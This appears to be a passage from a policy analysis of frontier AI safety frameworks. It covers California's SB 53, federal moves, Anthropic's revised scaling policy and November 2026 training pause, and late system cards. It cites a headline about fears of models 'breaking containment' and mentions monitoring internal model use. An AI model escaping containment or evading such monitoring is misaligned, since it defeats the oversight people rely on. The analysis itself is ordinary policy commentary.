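The main objection is that fining companies for breaking their promises encourages them to promise less. Suppose one company promises to finish its tests within 30 days and another promises to finish "in a timely manner". If both take 33 days, only the first has clearly broken its framework. SB 53 does little to discourage the vaguer promise.

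Checking is also the weaker half of California's system. The state doesn't approve frameworks or require audits, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the law. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. The law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, but it did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach, one of the most informative incidents of its first year.

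It may also be hard to find independent people to do the checking. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at Anthropic, another works at California's emergency office, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

It is reasonable to let companies choose their own tests while nobody knows which are best, but that is a poor reason to leave everything else to them. The state could already require a framework to name who approves a release and to set a deadline for warning victims of a breach, since neither depends on unsettled science.

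### The federal position

No federal law requires AI developers to have a safety framework. In June 2026 President Trump ordered his cybersecurity team to develop tests of how well American models can hack critical systems. By early August the White House had drafted a framework for companies to voluntarily submit models for testing before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Trump reportedly wanted to receive the models 30 days before release. By 2 October companies were starting to adopt a framework that Duball calls "self-regulatory" in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

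The government has still pressured companies in other ways. It used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order alone can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, and SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law where they conflict. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would require developers of leading models to disclose risks,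 according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack*.

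## Have the frameworks changed what companies do?

A framework binds a company if it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. Following the framework doesn't prove this, because a company that writes its own rules can write down what it already meant to do. The record since 2025 is mixed. Anthropic's framework probably led the company to introduce defences against biological weapons sooner. But Anthropic dropped its broadest promise as its models approached the thresholds, and the framework was probably not the main reason it slowed down in November 2026.

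### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

The best evidence that a framework can constrain a company comes from May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic's policy called for ASL-3 protections in that case, and the company applied them.

Without the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic's filters would probably have arrived later or covered less. The company had worried about biological weapons for years, so it would probably have built some defences anyway. But a version of the filters from early 2025 added almost a quarter to computing costs, which gave Anthropic a good commercial reason to wait for something cheaper. Anthropic says it developed the filters to comply with the standard, and the timing fits. It published a plan in October 2024 and held its public jailbreak challenge in February 2025, three months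 before it needed the filters.

Anthropic also notes that some other companies have added similar filters. This doesn't show that the rule was unnecessary, because Anthropic's main rivals had frameworks too. We can't tell from their behaviour what a company without one would have done.

The security half of ASL-3 is weaker evidence that the frameworks have changed what companies do. On 14 May 2025, shortly before announcing that the protections were in place, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It's hard to see why the company needed to make that change that month unless its defences would have failed the old standard, in which case it relaxed the standard just when following it would have delayed a release.

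### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy made a much larger promise. Its system of safety levels, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic also described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this language.

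The promise had always had an exception. Williams and Freund, writing on GovAI's blog, trace it through the footnotes. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version was much broader, applying if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

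Many readers still thought the promise was unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. Until February, Anthropic started from strong protections and needed a reason to weaken them. The real change was that it now starts from more modest ones and strengthens them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

One of the deleted promises may have been close to taking effect. Version 2.2 had a lower threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold and turned the requirement to make a strong case into a recommendation to the industry. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a reworded version of the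 higher threshold, so its models might well have reached the lower one during 2026.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models had "clearly approached" thresholds in some cases, and that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. It could have kept the old structure and made compliance easy by defining the future safety levels loosely, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

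Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would have paused, even if the promise to do so had stayed in its framework. They also point out that the company didn't lower any protection it was using at the time. If they are right, the February revision changed Anthropic's conduct less than its wording suggests. But the revision also made it less embarrassing for the company to release a future model with inadequate protections, because doing so would no longer break a well-known promise.

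### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay describes several separate measures, which press reports often presented as one.

| Measure | When it ends |
|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | When Anthropic has improved its filters against misuse; no date |
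| Limited internal use of one frontier model | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Pretraining of the next model put back from November | January at the earliest; later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
| A wait before using a new frontier model to help train later ones | 14 days for each model, as an experiment |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic is delaying it mainly to have time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported on 3 December that the January date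 still stood and that customers could still use the current models.

Anthropic's framework required little of this. In it, Anthropic promises filters only for chemical and biological weapons, and its promises to delay depend on competitors. One applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models. That sounds like a new decision, whereas an if-then commitment is supposed to settle the matter in advance.

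The same version of the framework was in force in August, when OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic declined to join, so any explanation has to start with what changed between August and November. In that time Anthropic decided it had met its research threshold, sold shares to the public and came under much heavier criticism. Voters also elected a Congress more likely to regulate AI. Part of the work began before August. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security since April, and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

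The framework may have had an indirect effect. Version 3.0 committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, including better security, once it reached the research threshold. Staff who wanted more time could have cited those goals. But the commitment doesn't require a delay, so Anthropic could have started training in November without breaking it.

It's also unclear how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had released a new model only three weeks earlier and that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. She also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. This is stronger evidence of a sacrifice than the timing of the pause, because those people would otherwise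 have been improving the next model.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will push back dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimates differ so much partly because research continues while the training run waits, so the run can start in January with better methods. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a model of future AI progress and are very uncertain, but they are useful for comparing the two measures.

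Some people suspect that the delay is no sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to the later stages anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. That is a reasonable argument against outright deception, but it doesn't rule out a real delay that happened to fall at a convenient time.

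### Is an honest weaker promise better?

The main defence of version 3.0 is that a careful company that stops alone can make the world more dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). The same month, it called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause together, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

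Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with numbers. The commenter supposed that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning the race, the risk of disaster is 30%. If it drops out, the risk rises to 40%. On these assumptions, stopping would make things worse, so Anthropic would be right to withdraw a promise to stop.

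The calculation favours Anthropic by assuming that it is safer than its rivals, which is its own judgment, and that dropping out wouldn't affect how fast they go. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's departure slowed the others enough to cut their risk from 40% to 25%, stopping would be the better choice.

Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread because rivals want the same recruits and customers. He says that candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. But he admits that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) highlights this admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and considers the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards badly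 inadequate. He thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing.

The other half of the defence is about honesty. Williams and Freund say Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third. They also relay Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or a pause.

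I find no fault with the logic of those three choices, but Williams and Freund themselves show that there were others.

Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have made it fall far behind its rivals, so competition doesn't explain why it left them out.

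They also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, which it has since done. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay proposes slowing AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety improves to match. This proposal is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but would apply to every company.

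Other critics are much harsher. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". In *AISN #86*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that the Center led the statement and that more than 1,000 people have signed it. The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it "joined" the coalition.

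The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze. They disagree about a lot. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that one of them is Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Nate Soares, who also signed, runs an institute that wants AI development stopped. Their signatures show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signers may not agree on what its framework should contain.

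"Quietly" is an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced in a long post that admitted what had failed. The word better fits the 2025 change to the insider rule. Williams and Freund agree with the statement that Anthropic's promises became weaker. They were rather negative at first and became more positive because of the new risk reports and roadmap, but they warn that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work and that other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

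### Late reports and a disputed reorganisation

System cards offer a simpler test, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date its card was published. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

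These companies had all promised some openness about their models' risks, but they evidently didn't require a finished report before releasing a model. They could also use words such as "experimental" and "frontier" to argue that no report was due yet. A company that publishes on time today may simply be obeying California's law, which has required risk summaries at release since January 2026.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 is harder to settle. Constantin notes that the *Financial Times* hasn't withdrawn its report despite OpenAI's denial, that nobody appears to have lost a job, and that OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of a share sale. The two sides may disagree mainly about whether people working in separate teams under one head of safety still count as a team.

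Separate teams can still write the reports that OpenAI's framework requires before a release. About a week after the reported change, the company warned that Astra might be Critical and tightened its security, so the process still worked in at least one important case. But the reorganisation could make OpenAI worse at noticing dangers that fall between biology and cybersecurity, and a framework that only requires reports would do little to prevent that.

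### What would show that a framework binds

The most direct evidence would be a record of what a company planned to do before its framework required a change. If staff had scheduled a launch for 1 March, a test result triggered a rule on 20 February, and the launch moved to May, the rule probably caused the delay. Companies could publish a list of such cases with the dates and the clause involved. The assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could check the list against internal messages, if the companies gave them access.

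It would also help to look at whether companies change a rule just before it becomes burdensome. A company that rewrites a rule at that point is less bound by it than one that applies it as written. Late revisions can be legitimate, since people learn most about a danger as it gets close. But if nearly all of them make the rules easier to meet, companies are more likely to be revising for convenience than because of what they have learned.

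Another way to judge whether the frameworks change what companies do is to compare companies with different rules. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't, yet both companies have restricted what their models will do for hackers. This suggests that a company can act on a danger without a threshold for it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its separate legal framework and has faced pressure from the US government.

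Anthropic's decision in January will be informative if the company says beforehand what level of security and alignment it needs. Falling short of that level and waiting while rivals trained larger models would be strong evidence that it can hold itself to a standard even at a significant competitive disadvantage. Outsiders will learn very little if it starts training on schedule and says only that it is satisfied.
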